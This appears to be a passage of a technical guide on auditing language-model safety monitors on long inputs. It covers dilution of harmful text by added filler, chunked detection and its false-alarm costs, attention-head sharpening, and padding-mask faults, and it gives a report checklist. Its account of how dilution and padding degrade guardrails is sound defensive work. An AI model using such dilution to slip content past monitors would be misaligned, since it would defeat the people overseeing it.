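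Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested three general-purpose models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B. They gave each model a numbered list of unrelated sentences, mostly from social media, and asked which were toxic, offensive or hateful. When they kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, both recall and precision fell. The fall in recall is the stronger evidence of dilution, because precision tends to fall whenever harmful sentences become rarer, even if the model judges each sentence just as accurately.

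As the harmful share rose from 5% to 50%, recall and precision for harmful sentences kept improving. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless sentences, was highest when about a quarter of the sentences were harmful. Above that, the models increasingly mistook harmless sentences for harmful ones. In long lists, the models marked roughly the right number of sentences as harmful but often chose the wrong ones, so a monitor that only estimates the amount of harmful content could look more accurate than it is.

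When Qwen2.5 7B judged offensive sentences one at a time, it caught 86.6% of the explicit ones but 59.1% of the implicit ones. An audit that uses only explicit items will probably overstate recall at every length.

### Chunked detection

If dilution is the main problem, an obvious remedy is to split a long input into short pieces, which Chen and colleagues call chunked detection. They cut the input into separate chunks of 64 to 512 words, run the guardrail on each, and flag the whole input if the guardrail flags any chunk. Meta's documentation for *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small classifier that can read only 512 tokens at once, similarly recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the segments in parallel.

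The best chunk size varied with length, so Chen and colleagues chose a size for each combination of guardrail, length, and text type (prompt or response), and could choose not to use chunks. The system first runs the guardrail on the whole input, then on the chunks if the first pass flags nothing. The table shows average results for six guardrails on the LongGuard test set, alongside results for a second remedy, attention-head sharpening.

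| Method | F1 | Precision | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input only | 64.9 | 82.4% | 16.9% |
| Chunked detection | 82.0 | 80.3% | 29.4% |
| Attention-head sharpening | 76.4 | 82.7% | 21.9% |

Chunking improved the guardrails' ability to distinguish unsafe inputs from safe ones, but by less than the gain in F1 suggests. Unsafe items make up about 58% of the test set, so a monitor that flagged every input would have an F1 of 73.3. The ordinary guardrails scored below that, and chunked detection scored about 9 points above it. The published precision and false-positive rates imply that recall rose from roughly 58% to 87%, much more than the 12.5-point increase in false alarms.

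Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful inputs are. If 10 of 1,000 inputs were harmful, the same rates would mean about three more harmful inputs caught and about 124 more false alarms. The researchers chose chunk sizes to maximize F1 on data where most inputs were unsafe. An operator whose traffic is mostly harmless would have to choose them again, with a limit on false alarms.

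False alarms become more common as the number of chunks grows, as they do under any rule that scores an input by its worst window. The next table shows the share of safe inputs flagged at a fixed chunk size, averaged over the six guardrails.

| Total words | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 30.8% | 24.9% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
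| 4,096 | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 64.2% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 29.7% |
| 32,768 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

The longest inputs contain 512 chunks of 64 words. If these chunks were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per additional chunk would explain the whole rise from 21.8% to 75.5%. The filler had also passed guardrail screening, so the rates would probably be higher on ordinary text.

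Shorter pieces can also cause more false alarms because they lack context. In the extreme case, when Ghorbanpour and Fraser had Llama 3 check one sentence at a time, it caught 98.4% of toxic sentences, but its precision was only 28.4%. Their figures imply that it flagged about 30% of the harmless sentences.

Chunked detection also did well on data that the researchers had not used to choose chunk sizes. On two collections of long attack prompts, average recall rose from 73.6% to 100% and from 65.0% to 81.3%. These collections contain no safe items, so they can't be used to measure false alarms. Part of the gain on the first collection came from making verdicts readable. Without chunking, 88.1% of the guardrail YuFeng-XGuard's outputs on that collection were unreadable.

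Two collections of long model responses did include safe items. Average F1 rose from 51.8 to 78.5 on the first and from 53.6 to 76.0 on the second. The false-positive rate rose from 26.3% to 31.5% on the first but fell from 24.9% to 23.7% on the second. Chunks can only add flags in this system, so the fall presumably came from safe items whose verdicts had been unreadable.

The gains differed greatly between guardrails. Averaged over all five test sets, the main measure (F1 or recall) rose by 40.0 points for NemotronGuard V3 and 1.8 for Qwen3Guard-Gen, and fell by 0.1 for PolyGuard. If a monitor already handles long inputs well, chunking may do little except add false alarms.

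The increase in token use is moderate. The system processed 1.44 times as many tokens as a single run of the guardrail at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. For most long inputs, the guardrail processes the text once as a whole and again in chunks, and each chunk needs its own copy of the instructions. However, a 32,768-word input divided into 256-word chunks requires 128 separate runs, which may cause delays unless the operator runs many of them in parallel.

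Chunked detection can miss harm that is apparent only when a reader considers several chunks together.

Attention-head sharpening makes the most selective attention heads concentrate more strongly on the tokens they already weight most, without splitting the text. It processed 1.48 to 1.76 times as many tokens as a single run and caused fewer false alarms than chunking, but improved F1 less. It also requires access to the guardrail's internal calculations, which an operator using a commercial service normally lacks.

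*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, names length penalties as a reason to expect models' written reasoning to become less monitorable, because they reward a model for compressing it. A developer who trains a model to write less, hoping to avoid dilution in a monitor that reads its reasoning, could therefore make that reasoning harder to monitor.

### Padding added by the software

Padding added by software can also change a monitor's verdict, even if the text stays the same. Software that processes several texts at once usually adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. An attention mask should make the model ignore these tokens, but if the software omits or mishandles the mask, the model treats them as part of the text.

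In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) reproduced this fault in ten chat models. The unmasked padding changed the models' internal activations, and several older or smaller models gave much worse answers. The researchers did not test separate guardrails, but many guardrails use the same kinds of model and are probably vulnerable too.

The amount of padding depends on the longest input in the batch, so this fault could make a verdict depend on unrelated inputs. It would also distort an audit that adds harmless text. If the operator processes the short items in the same batch as long ones, the short items get the most padding, which makes the baseline for every comparison wrong.

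The fix is to mask the padding correctly. To check the mask, the operator can score each item alone and again in a batch with longer inputs. Each item's two scores should match except for tiny rounding differences.

### What to report

An average over all lengths is not enough, because it depends on how many inputs of each length the operator tested. The worst result in the grid is more informative, but it tends to exaggerate the problem. Suppose true recall is 80% in all 80 combinations and each has 200 harmful items. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured recall will be about 73% on average, just by chance. The operator should therefore retest the worst combination on new items.

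A report on the audit should include:

- Recall and the false-positive rate at every length, with the number of items, confidence intervals, and the results for the items without filler.
- The share of failed or unreadable outputs for harmful and safe items at each length, and what the system does with an input when this happens.
- The combination of length, position and filler with the lowest recall and the one with the highest false-positive rate, each with its result on new items.
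- The source, language and topic of the filler, and how the operator checked that it was harmless. If guardrails screened it, the report should name them.
- The version of the monitor, its thresholds, any chunk size, and the length at which the software cuts off an input.
- The lengths that the audit did not cover, and the share of real traffic that falls in that range.
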